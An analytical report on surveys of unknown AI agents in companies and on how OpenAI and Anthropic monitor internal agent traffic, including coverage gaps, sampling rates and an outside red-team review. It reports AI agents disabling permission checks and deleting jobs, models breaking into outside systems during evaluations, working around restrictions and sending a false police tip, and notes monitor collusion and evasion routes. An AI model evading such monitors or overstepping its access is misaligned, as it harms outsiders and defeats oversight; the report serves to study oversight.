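Respondents had better procedures for setting agents up than for shutting them down. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% clearly documented what each agent was for and 68% reviewed agents' permissions. But only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired agents they no longer needed. An agent that remains after its project ends may keep its passwords and permissions even when everyone who knew about it has left. So a company can lose track of an agent it originally registered.

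The Alliance's announcements paraphrase the questions, and the paraphrases differ. In the Alliance's version, the 82% had found at least one agent or workflow previously unknown to their security or IT staff. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), written for Token Security, describes agents or workflows created without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams. An agent that the retailer's AI ethics committee had approved without telling IT would fit the first description but not the second. Both descriptions include "workflows", so some respondents may have counted ordinary automation that uses no language model.

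The press release makes a stronger claim than either in its headline, which is that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". But the respondents said they had found agents, so those agents were no longer unknown.

### How many people gave both answers

If 68% were confident and 82% had found an unknown agent, many people must have said both. Of 418 respondents, about 284 were confident and 343 had found an agent. These add up to 627, which is 209 more than the number of people who took part, so at least 209 must be in both groups:

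$$0.68 + 0.82 - 1 = 0.50$$

This assumes that both percentages cover all 418 respondents, which fits how Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports them. The minimum is much lower for repeated discoveries. By the same calculation, at least 9% of respondents were confident and had found unknown agents more than once.

The true overlap is at least 50% and could be as high as 68%. Where it falls in that range matters for judging whether confident companies are better informed.

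| Overlap | Confident respondents who found an unknown agent | Other respondents who found one |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 209 of 284 (74%) | 134 of 134 (100%) |
| Confidence makes no difference | 233 of 284 (82%) | 110 of 134 (82%) |
| Largest possible | 284 of 284 (100%) | 59 of 134 (44%) |

All three rows are consistent with the published totals. Confident respondents may have found unknown agents less often than the others, equally often, or more than twice as often. The Alliance could show which is true by publishing how often each group found them.

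### Whether this proves overconfidence

The Alliance says the two figures together signal "a mismatch between perception and reality". Simko calls it "a confidence gap with real consequences". Many respondents may be overconfident, but the figures don't establish that.

Suppose one company has 100 agents, and each month a new one appears without registration. The company searches constantly and finds each new agent after about two weeks. On average, it is unaware of half an agent at any time, so it knows about more than 99% of its agents. A second company also knows about 100 agents, but has another 100 that it doesn't know about. It discovered an unregistered agent last June, after the agent emailed customers by mistake, and has not looked for others. The security chiefs at both companies could report high confidence and say that they had discovered an unknown agent in the past year, but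 only the second would be overconfident.

Finding an unknown agent shows that one got past the managed channels, but also that the company can find some of the agents that do. The 18% who found nothing may have excellent registration, or they may never have searched. The timing is also unclear, since a company might have discovered a dozen agents in the spring, bought a discovery tool in the summer, and had good reason for confidence by January.

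The 82% figure also doesn't measure how many unknown agents each company discovered. A bank that discovered one unknown agent among 2,000 counts the same as a bank that discovered 1,500.

Some evidence, however, suggests that high confidence may not be well founded. It ought to rest on something, such as a good list of agents, and few companies seem to have one. In late 2025 the Alliance surveyed 285 IT and security professionals for Strata Identity, another security company. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 21% kept a real-time registry of agents and 32% kept one that was not real-time, so only 53% had any registry. If the people in the Token survey were similar, at least 15% of them were confident without any registry, and at least 47% without a real-time one. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and some companies may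 have built a registry in the months between the surveys.

Registries often have gaps too. Among organizations that kept one, 60% used a custom or standalone database, 42% used the system that manages logins, 34% used an internal service registry, and 17% used an outside agent platform. These figures add up to 153%, which means many organizations listed agents in more than one place. Each list may cover only some of the agents, and the company has to match entries across lists to count them.

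The Token survey is therefore good evidence that agents often get past managed channels, at least among the kind of people who answered it. It also suggests that some companies are probably overconfident, but it can't show how common overconfidence is because it has no independent count to compare with each respondent's belief.

### Who wrote the questions and who answered them

Token Security co-wrote the questionnaire with the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts, who then analyzed the answers themselves. In a notice for an earlier survey, the Alliance said that sponsors have "no added influence on the content development", which is hard to reconcile with letting a sponsor help write the questions. Even if everyone acted in good faith, Token Security sells discovery tools, so it has more reason to ask whether companies have ever found an unknown agent than to ask what share of their agents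 they know about.

The respondents probably weren't typical either. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, which appears to be the invitation to this survey, said the questions would cover "shadow agents or unexpected autonomous workflows". Participation was voluntary, with gift cards and headphones as prizes, and someone who had just found a shadow agent might well be more interested in taking part. According to the invitation, the survey had about 29 questions and took five minutes. That is roughly ten seconds per question, too short to check a registry.

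Other vendors then repeated the result. Salt Security's chief executive cites the 82% in Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* (2026) and calls it "a governance crisis". His company sells security software too, and his remark adds no new evidence about how many agents are unknown.

### Surveys in which confidence is low

Several other surveys find low confidence, which suggests that companies are not generally overconfident about their agents. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), only 47% of 306 security chiefs and other senior security executives agreed with the statement "I know where my agents are," and fewer than 30% agreed strongly. In Pathlock's *Enterprises Are Handing AI Agents Financial Workflows* (2026), 51% of 286 IT, compliance and security decision-makers were not confident that they knew all the agents in their systems. Both companies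 sell software that controls access to computer systems.

The Alliance's surveys for other sponsors also found low confidence. In the survey for Strata, only 18% of respondents were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents effectively (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Alliance also surveyed 445 people in September and November 2025 for Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents. In that survey, 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had low or no confidence (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026).

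The respondents to these three Alliance surveys had similar jobs and answered within about five months of one another, so the difference between 16% or 18% and 68% is more likely to come from the questions than from who answered or when. One survey asked about detecting threats, another about managing identities, and the third about seeing agents. A security manager might be sure that she can see the company's agents and still doubt that she would notice an attacker taking one over.

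Two surveys sponsored by Okta and run by the same research firm show an even larger change. In March 2026, 90% of 292 executives said they were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools. The 47% comes from a survey completed in June. The mix of countries can't explain the drop, because every country in the June survey was also in the March one, when the lowest confidence in any country was 82%, in Canada.

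The two surveys asked different people different questions. In March, Okta's research firm recruited chief executives, technology chiefs and vice presidents, 91% of whom led or oversaw teams responsible for AI. In June it recruited people who run security, who are more likely to hear about a rogue agent and may also want a larger budget to deal with it. "Visibility into AI tools" is also vague enough that a good list of approved chatbots might satisfy it, whereas a single unexpected agent could disprove "I know where my agents are". Okta strengthened the second claim by describing the 47% as confident that they could identify *all* of their agents, although the statement did not include the word "all".

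The share of respondents counted as confident also depends on the cutoff. In the Strata survey, another 35% were moderately confident, so a report could accurately say that either 18% or 53% were confident.

| Survey | Respondents | Answer about confidence | Reported AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Token, January 2026 | 418 IT and security staff | 68% highly confident in visibility into agents | 65% in the past year |
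| Alliance for Zenity, late 2025 | 445 IT and security staff | 16% highly confident of detecting threats specific to agents | 47% in the past year |
| Alliance for Strata, late 2025 | 285 IT and security staff | 18% highly confident that identity systems can manage agents | – |
| Okta, March 2026 | 292 executives | 90% confident in visibility into AI tools | 58% in the past year, including close calls |
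| Okta, June 2026 | 306 security executives | 47% know where their agents are | – |
| Pathlock, May 2026 | 286 decision-makers | 51% not confident they know all agents | 23% |

The incident figures vary almost as much as the confidence figures. Pathlock counted incidents that needed investigation and remediation, and 31% of its respondents weren't sure whether they had had any. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with 88.4% of organizations reporting at least one agent-related "breach" in a year. AvePoint, which sells software for managing agents, counted "shadow AI identities created or misused" and inadequate logging as breaches. By that definition, an employee who sets up an unapproved agent might cause a breach even if the agent does no harm.

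Sponsors can use either high or low confidence to sell their products. Okta described the confident executives as overconfident and recommended its discovery tool. When the security chiefs lacked confidence, it recommended discovery again, along with another of its products. SecureWorld presents the Pathlock survey as further evidence of a "blind spot". But people who admit they may not know about all their agents are not overconfident, and may be judging their position correctly.

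### Counts of what companies run

Counts of the software that companies run would be better evidence, but few exist. Reco produced one by analyzing anonymized *telemetry* (data that software automatically collects about how people use it) from large companies. Muncaster reports that 80% of the AI tools operated without oversight by the IT department.

Telemetry avoids the problems of self-reports, but this figure still doesn't measure how many agents are unknown. Reco counted AI tools, and not all of them are agents. A tool can also lack oversight even though IT knows about it, for example because nobody has had time to review it. Like the counts of cloud services, the figure gives every tool equal weight, however little anyone uses it.

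Reco also estimates that small and medium-sized businesses have 414 unapproved tools per 1,000 employees. That is about 20 in a company of 50, which is plausible whether Reco counts different products or every copy in use. In a company of 1,000, 414 would be a remarkable number of different products, but not of copies of a few popular chatbots. The telemetry came from large companies, so the figure for smaller ones must come from other data or extrapolation.

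ThreatDown's *74% of organizations exposed to shadow AI* comes closer to comparing what companies believed with a count. Most of the companies expected to have five or fewer AI tools, but 30% had at least 16, and 74% had more than they expected. They assumed that about 33% of their staff used AI, while the median was 58%. This looks like the pattern in the cloud counts of a decade earlier. But ThreatDown, part of the security company Malwarebytes, published it to promote a new detection product and did not say how many companies it covered or how it counted the tools.

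In Okta's March survey of executives and workers, 52% of the 492 workers had used an AI tool without explicit approval, and 24% did so regularly. Okta takes this as evidence that the 90% of executives who were confident are wrong. But the workers didn't necessarily work for the same companies as the executives. All the workers had used AI at work in the previous three months, so the figure for staff in general is probably lower. The 52% also includes anyone who had ever done this, even once. And executives can have good visibility into unapproved tools, since a web gateway can record a banned chatbot as easily as an approved one.

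None of these counts measures the share of a company's agents that its security staff already knew about, which is the number needed to test a claim about agents. The best current evidence is indirect.

### Visibility for running systems and visibility for assurance

To explain why people can be confident and still find unknown agents, the Alliance distinguishes *operational visibility* from *assurance-grade oversight*. A team has operational visibility if it has a good enough idea of what is running to deploy agents and fix them when they break. It has assurance-grade oversight only if it is confident that it has identified every agent, authorized or not, and that each one has a defined scope and is subject to controls.

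The retailer's IT team might know about the 40 agents that staff depend on most. That is enough for the team to find the fault and restart the delivery agent when it stops working. But if the board asks whether any agent can send customers' addresses outside the company, the team can check only those 40, and will miss the analyst's script and the assistant on the sales manager's account.

The second kind of visibility matters more as companies let agents work without asking permission. In the Token survey, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks on their own but required a person to review riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks. If an agent went beyond its scope, 38% required human approval, 24% required a log entry, and 11% blocked the action automatically. All of these responses require someone to have defined the agent's scope, and a security team can't do that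 for an agent it doesn't know about. The company might think a person reviews every risky action, when this is true only for registered agents.

This distinction could explain some of the difference between surveys. People asked about visibility in general may think of the agents they work with, while those asked whether they know where all their agents are may think of the ones they could have missed. Similarly, Itamar Apelblat, Token Security's chief executive, says in a webinar (*65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents*, 2026) that many security leaders first answer "yes" when he asks whether they have visibility, then change their answer as the conversation continues. They can see the agents the company has approved but miss coding agents on employees' own machines and automations that staff have built.

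Apelblat sells discovery software, so these conversations may be partly sales calls, where customers have a reason to agree that a problem exists. The Alliance also offered its explanation after the results were in. It doesn't report in its announcements that it asked respondents which kind of visibility they meant, so its explanation of the 68% is a reasonable guess. A researcher could test it by asking a random half of respondents about general visibility and the other half about knowing every agent. If confidence were much lower in the second group, the high figures would mostly reflect an easy question.

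Even knowing about every agent would not give full assurance. Among security chiefs in Okta's June survey who were fully confident they knew where their agents were, about 80% were still highly concerned about agents having too much access. In the Strata survey, only 28% of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in every environment, and 84% doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behavior or access.

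### Whether confident companies know more

AvePoint surveyed 750 leaders responsible for data, security or AI, according to IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents*. Unusually, it published the results by level of confidence. Of the leaders who were "very confident" that they could prevent unauthorized access to data through AI, 72% had such an incident in the past year, as did 62% of those who were "extremely confident".

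AvePoint interprets these figures as evidence that confidence is misplaced, and rates this high do suggest that much of it is. But the most confident group reported fewer incidents. Their confidence may partly reflect better control, or they may have been worse at noticing incidents. AvePoint's article gives no rate for people who were less confident, so it is hard to say whether confidence predicts incidents.

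In the same survey, 76.5% of respondents were very or extremely confident that they could detect shadow agents, while 21.1% didn't know whether anyone was using unapproved tools to build agents. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they add up to less than 100% and could describe entirely different people. The share who didn't know whether employees used unapproved generative AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year. AvePoint calls this a collapse in visibility, but it could also mean that more people now realize how little they know.

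To settle the question, researchers would first need to ask the person responsible for agents at each company to estimate what share of them the company's registry contained. An outside team would then search every company, using the same method and the same definition of an agent. It could thoroughly search a random selection of staff computers and accounts, and look for agents in the settings of software the company already uses. The result for each company would be the share of the agents found that were already in its registry when the search began.

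Suppose the registries held 80% of the agents at confident companies and 60% at the others. Confidence would then be informative, although a company that had claimed 95% would still be overconfident. If both groups had about 60%, a board or regulator could learn almost nothing from a company's confidence. If the share typically varied by about 25 percentage points from one company to another, 100 companies in each group would be enough for a roughly 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

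An easier improvement would be to ask how long each unknown agent had been running before someone found it, and how they found it. If two companies discover unregistered agents at the same steady rate, but one takes eight months to find each agent and the other takes two weeks, the slower company has about 16 times as many still to be found. This method leaves out agents that nobody ever finds, so it would still make companies look better informed than they are.

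Companies that sell discovery tools could already collect much of this evidence. Before switching on the product for a new customer, they could ask the customer to estimate in writing how many agents it would find. They could then publish the estimates beside the counts, including those from customers who guessed correctly. Their customers would not be a random sample, but each estimate and count would come from the same company.

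## How far AI labs can see their own internal agents

An ordinary company has to look for its AI agents in bills, login records and network traffic, but an AI lab can look directly at the requests sent to its own models. Its staff mostly use those models, which run on computers the lab controls, so almost every agent they start has to send its requests to the lab.

In March 2026 OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues something its developers and users didn't intend. The monitor was another AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which could read an agent's instructions, written reasoning and actions. OpenAI said the more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The remaining traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups, which OpenAI was working to cover.

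### What the 99.9% is a share of

OpenAI reported its coverage as a share of traffic, which can be higher than the share of agents covered. Suppose 900 of a lab's agents each send its models 10,000 requests a day, and another 100 agents, on unusual setups, each send 90. If the lab monitors only the first 900, it covers 99.9% of requests but only 90% of agents. A researcher who builds her own setup may also be doing less routine work than average, so the unmonitored traffic could carry more risk than its share suggests.

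The figure also covers only coding. It would leave out agents that search documents or organize meetings for staff, and it might leave out models that act as agents during training or safety tests.

"Less than 0.1%" refers to traffic that the monitor did not read, so OpenAI needed another way to estimate it. Most companies would have to guess, but a lab can do better. The furniture retailer's analyst could write a script without IT ever hearing about it. If she worked at a lab and her script used the lab's model, every request would reach the lab's servers, which could count it whether or not a monitor read it. The servers could also count requests from any agents her script started, because those agents need the model too. The lab could then compare the requests it served with the requests it monitored, much as an auditor starts from payments to look for unrecorded debts.

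This is a strong reason to trust a lab's coverage figure more than a typical company's agent registry. But a count of requests can still miss a lot of activity. A lab may serve its models through several systems but count requests on only one. An employee may use another company's model, or an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run. An agent may write a program that runs every night without calling a model again, so the agent's effects continue after its requests stop. The count also doesn't show who is responsible for the requests, or whether 10,000 of them came from one agent or fifty.

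### Comparing the monitor with staff reports

OpenAI checked its monitor against reports from employees and said that it had flagged every case staff had independently reported, along with others they had not. This was a useful test because it could have revealed cases that the monitor had missed.

A monitor that catches every case employees report may still miss others. A capture-recapture estimate would put the number of missed cases at zero, but it assumes the two sources are independent, and they probably aren't. Employees are likely to report an agent when it does something odd in front of them, and monitors also find odd behavior most easily. Staff won't report an agent that quietly does the wrong thing in a long run that nobody reads, so comparing the monitor's findings with their reports can't show whether the monitor would have caught it.

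The number of reports matters too. If staff had reported 20 cases and the monitor had caught them all, it could still be missing up to 14% of similar cases, at the 95% confidence level. The check would be even weaker evidence of coverage. If 10% of traffic never reached the monitor, there would be a 12% chance that all 20 reported cases came from the monitored 90%.

Another concern is that OpenAI monitors its models with a very similar model. If an agent had a reason to hide something, a monitor built from the same model might share that reason. OpenAI staff have acknowledged the risk of collusion and say they run several monitors, including older models, over each transcript.

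### An outside estimate of OpenAI's coverage

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a more demanding test. From July 21 to August 11, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, and one from the safety organization Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring. They had read access to OpenAI's internal code, monitor settings and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They spent much of their effort estimating what fraction of agent traffic OpenAI monitored.

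The public account is short, but Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) includes some estimates. METR called traffic "eligible" if OpenAI's system was supposed to send it to a monitor. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and the Responses API is one way software sends requests to OpenAI's models.

| Traffic inside OpenAI | Estimate |
|---|---|
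| Coding traffic (OpenAI's own figure, March 2026) | 99.9% monitored |
| Codex traffic through the Responses API | 99.2% eligible |
| All agent traffic through the Responses API from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | 75–94% eligible |
| Eligible Codex traffic, May to July 2026 | about 90% monitored |
| Agents on the internal research service | METR could not tell how many there were |

METR's 99.2% for coding agents is close to OpenAI's claim of 99.9%, but its range for agents in general is much lower, at 75% to 94%. METR said that range could be wrong in either direction. A reader who took 99.9% to mean "nearly all of OpenAI's agents" would therefore have been too optimistic, even if the figure was accurate for coding.

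METR estimated that a technical gap left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July, but this estimate is very uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to measure the gap. Together with the 99.2%, the estimate implies that OpenAI monitored about 89% of Codex traffic in those months. The March figure may still have been correct at the time. OpenAI's staff had found the gap before the testers arrived, and fixed it during the exercise.

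The research service matters more for the argument that a lab can count its own requests. Two people with access to OpenAI's code and documents could not work out how much agent traffic went through the service. If it carried a fifth of all agent traffic and none of that reached a monitor, 85% coverage of everything else would mean 68% coverage overall. OpenAI may be able to calculate the service's actual share of traffic, but METR's experience suggests that the figure wasn't readily available.

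The testers also found ways agents could in principle avoid monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told METR it had since fixed all of those that affected its production safeguards and had greatly changed what the monitoring system was meant to cover. METR has not checked either statement. Its estimates describe the system on or before July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so coverage could now be considerably higher.

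### How much of its traffic Anthropic monitors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more detail about its own coverage. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on internal monitoring, including a section on the monitoring's limitations. The sampling rates below come from passages that thezvi quotes in condensed form in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic monitors most internal use *offline*, meaning after the agent has acted. One monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only what the agent wrote. Another, based on Claude Opus 4.8, also reads what the agent was responding to. The last two columns show the chance that Anthropic would select at least one of 10 or 100 transcripts if it picked each one independently at the given rate.

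| Internal traffic | Monitor reads | Share selected | At least 1 of 10 | At least 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Common coding agents, where an action might have a real impact | Input and output | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% | 40% | 99% |
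| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| All traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, not consistently | 0.2% | 2% |

At a rate of 0.2%, a single transcript has a 0.2% chance of selection. For 100 transcripts, the chance that Anthropic selects at least one is

$$1 - 0.998^{100} \approx 18\%.$$

Sampling 0.2% of transcripts can find a problem that happens often. If 1% of 100,000 transcripts contained some kind of misbehavior, Anthropic would have an 86% chance of selecting at least one example. If only one transcript contained it, the chance would be 0.2%. About 350 transcripts would have to contain it for an even chance, and about 1,500 for a 95% chance. The rarest behavior could also be the most serious, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers.

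A selected transcript may still go unnoticed. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week. According to thezvi, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also discarded most of the real cases. If it discards half of them, the 18% chance for 100 transcripts falls to about 10%, even if the first monitor flags every bad transcript it reads.

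Much of the large gap between these rates and OpenAI's 99.9% comes from what each lab chose to count. Anthropic included a row for all its traffic, most of which is probably harmless. If it had published only the first row, it could have claimed 100%. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also notes that about half of the text from agent software reaches the second monitor at some point, which is more than the 25% rate suggests, possibly because each new request repeats the earlier conversation, so a monitor that reads one request also reads much of what came before it.

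Anthropic's monitors also cover only "most" internal users and skip some kinds of non-coding work. Anthropic logs most of the skipped traffic, so investigators can review it later, but logging alone won't alert anyone to a problem.

Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in its system but withheld the details from the public version of the report. When it asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't name the ones it had in mind. This is only mildly reassuring, since a model that planned to use a weakness might not mention it. A METR employee who tested the system for three weeks in February and March found several more, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

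### Agents that nobody was logging

ai.rud.is recounts an incident from the August report in which Anthropic neither logged nor monitored one employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs on the cluster, which was how Anthropic learned that the agents existed.

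Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. It can't confirm this, because it has no record of what the agent did or why. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. At the time of the report, however, its offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

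The employee presumably knew about the first agent, but the people responsible for monitoring did not. The agents were therefore close to shadow agents, even though they ran on the lab's own model and computers. The lab could have counted their requests, but it had not set up logging for this user.

The case also shows why incidents are a poor guide to how many unmonitored agents exist. If one in 50 unlogged runs does damage that somebody notices, then for every run the lab learns about, there are on average 49 it doesn't. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real ratio, and Anthropic may not know it either without logs.

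### A filter that was off for eleven months

Another failure involved human users of Claude rather than agents. Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers chat with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

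The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged. Anyone who looked for flagged conversations from these workers would have found none, just as they would have if the filters had been working and nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

The outage was still going on when Anthropic published the first report in this series, the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). That edition listed these real-time filters among Anthropic's protections and rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low but not negligible". From its publication until April, the assessment therefore relied partly on a control that was not running for tens of thousands of people. In August, Anthropic revised the February rating to "low".

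Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could investigate afterward by searching them with a newer model. Excluding the company's deliberate tests, the search flagged 62 conversations, none of which showed worrying misuse. This makes serious harm from the outage unlikely, though the search covered only the transcripts Anthropic still had and could have missed misuse that the model failed to detect.

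A lab can easily detect this kind of failure. If Anthropic had sent a harmless test message through the vendors' platform each day, worded so that the filter should block it, the first unblocked message would have revealed the problem. This is like setting up test agents to check whether a search finds them, but simpler, because the lab only needs to know whether the filter is on.

### Break-ins that Anthropic found months later

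Between January and July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration let it reach the real internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions, which is normal when a lab measures a model's capabilities.

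Anthropic announced three of the incidents on July 30. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company on September 2 that the earliest had happened in April and that Anthropic began looking through its evaluation transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. He added that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Nobody can know whether those systems would have caught them eventually, but they missed the April incident for about three months.

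At OpenAI, the problem was instead that the people who knew about unauthorized communication by its models did not recognize its importance. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI's report on its own incident acknowledged that an internal team had noticed the communication in late May, almost two months before the disclosure, but had not escalated it.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes these as the transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic found three incidents in them, but thezvi mistakes the number of transcripts searched for the number of times Claude had unintended access to the internet.

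That belief was incomplete. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this on September 9, a week after Casar asked whether the three incidents were the only ones.

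Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. These came from many kinds of evaluation and training, and included the logs of agents that other agents had started. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as bad or worse.

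This search is much better evidence than the first because it didn't depend on Anthropic guessing correctly where the problem might be. Finding the four known incidents again adds only a little, because a search that misses a third of all incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time, and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search. The search also relied on transcripts, so it could not have found anything done by the unlogged employee's agents.

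Routine sampling had little chance of catching the break-ins. According to ai.rud.is, all the incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating took place on traffic sampled at 0.2%. That is doubtful for the one that happened in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, but it may be right for the rest. If each of the first three incidents had been a single transcript, sampling at 0.2% would have had a 0.6% chance of selecting at least one of them.

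The AISI incident came to light much faster. The institute ran one challenge 122 times between July 25 and 28, and ten of the runs led to unauthorized actions against real targets on the internet. It disclosed this publicly on August 4. The institute had given the models internet access deliberately, so it had more reason to watch what they did with it, and 122 runs are much easier to check than 141,006.

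### What Anthropic changed

Casar first wrote to Anthropic on August 10, and the company replied on August 24. In his second letter, he quoted it as saying that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behavior. Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could test this without the logs, which it had not released. He also said that Anthropic had not answered the question of how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. That number would be more useful to outsiders than an account of the incidents Anthropic chose to disclose, if the company also explained how it searched for such incidents.

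Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) acknowledged that the company's earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those outside partners had built. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it had only run automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterward. It has now built a filter that detects in real time when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

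Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use, so its coverage since then is probably higher than the rates in the table above. It did not give new rates or say what share of agents "most" represents.

Perhaps the most important change is a set of controls that Anthropic was still building into its internal model service to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These would use the lab's main advantage over other companies, which is that it could refuse to serve unmonitored agents instead of searching for them. A setup like the unlogged employee's would stop working until somebody fixed it.

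Anthropic disclosed more late discoveries in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had taken actions it shouldn't have on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers one case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip through a website about unsolved murders. The police site treated the tip as spam, but the department objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

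Anthropic considered the harm from these actions minimal. The actions don't necessarily contradict its September search, which ruled out only incidents as serious as the four break-ins, but its agents were still affecting outsiders in ways it learned about only weeks or months later. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

### What METR could conclude

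Outside reviewers have given the labs' claims mixed support. In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them very hard to detect or shut down. It expected the agents to become substantially more capable of this within months.

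The four companies gave METR access to their best internal models and private information about how they monitored them, and had no right to block the report. But METR disclosed that any company could drop out without the public learning of it, and that companies could remove private details about themselves. METR also said it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore better evidence about the industry than about any one lab.

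In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", partly because of its internal monitoring. It did not know that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model the assessment focused on, had broken into outside systems the month before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. These ratings concern catastrophic harm, so knowing about the January break-in might not by itself have changed the February rating.

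METR reviewed the August rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. This is a serious criticism of the monitoring, because monitoring should become more valuable as models become more capable and the main reason for the low rating stops applying.

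The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its August report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would therefore probably have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitoring directly or assess the changes of August 31.

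Testing monitoring coverage would require someone inside the lab. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check specific claims, starting with the claim that monitors run everywhere the company uses its models. They would also check that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment and that the company can trust the monitors themselves. A first pilot with OpenAI is planned.

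An embedded evaluator could check coverage without relying on the lab's list of agents. She could estimate how many requests the processors running the models served in a week, then compare that number with the logs. If the processors served 100 million requests and the logs contain 92 million, the lab would need to explain the other 8 million. This would be a good way to estimate the size of a service like the one METR could not measure at OpenAI. The estimate would need to be fairly precise, since a 5% error would hide a gap of a few million requests. It would also exclude agents that staff run on another company's model.

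## What AI labs can see of agents run by others

A lab can count requests from its customers' agents as it can those from its own staff, but it knows much less about what produces the customers' requests. The customer may have written the agent, chosen its tools and started it on a computer the lab can't inspect. If the customer runs an open-weight model, the lab receives no requests at all.

### Four levels of visibility

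Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts: the model, the *harness* of instructions and guardrails it works under, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. How much a developer can see depends largely on how many of these parts it supplies.

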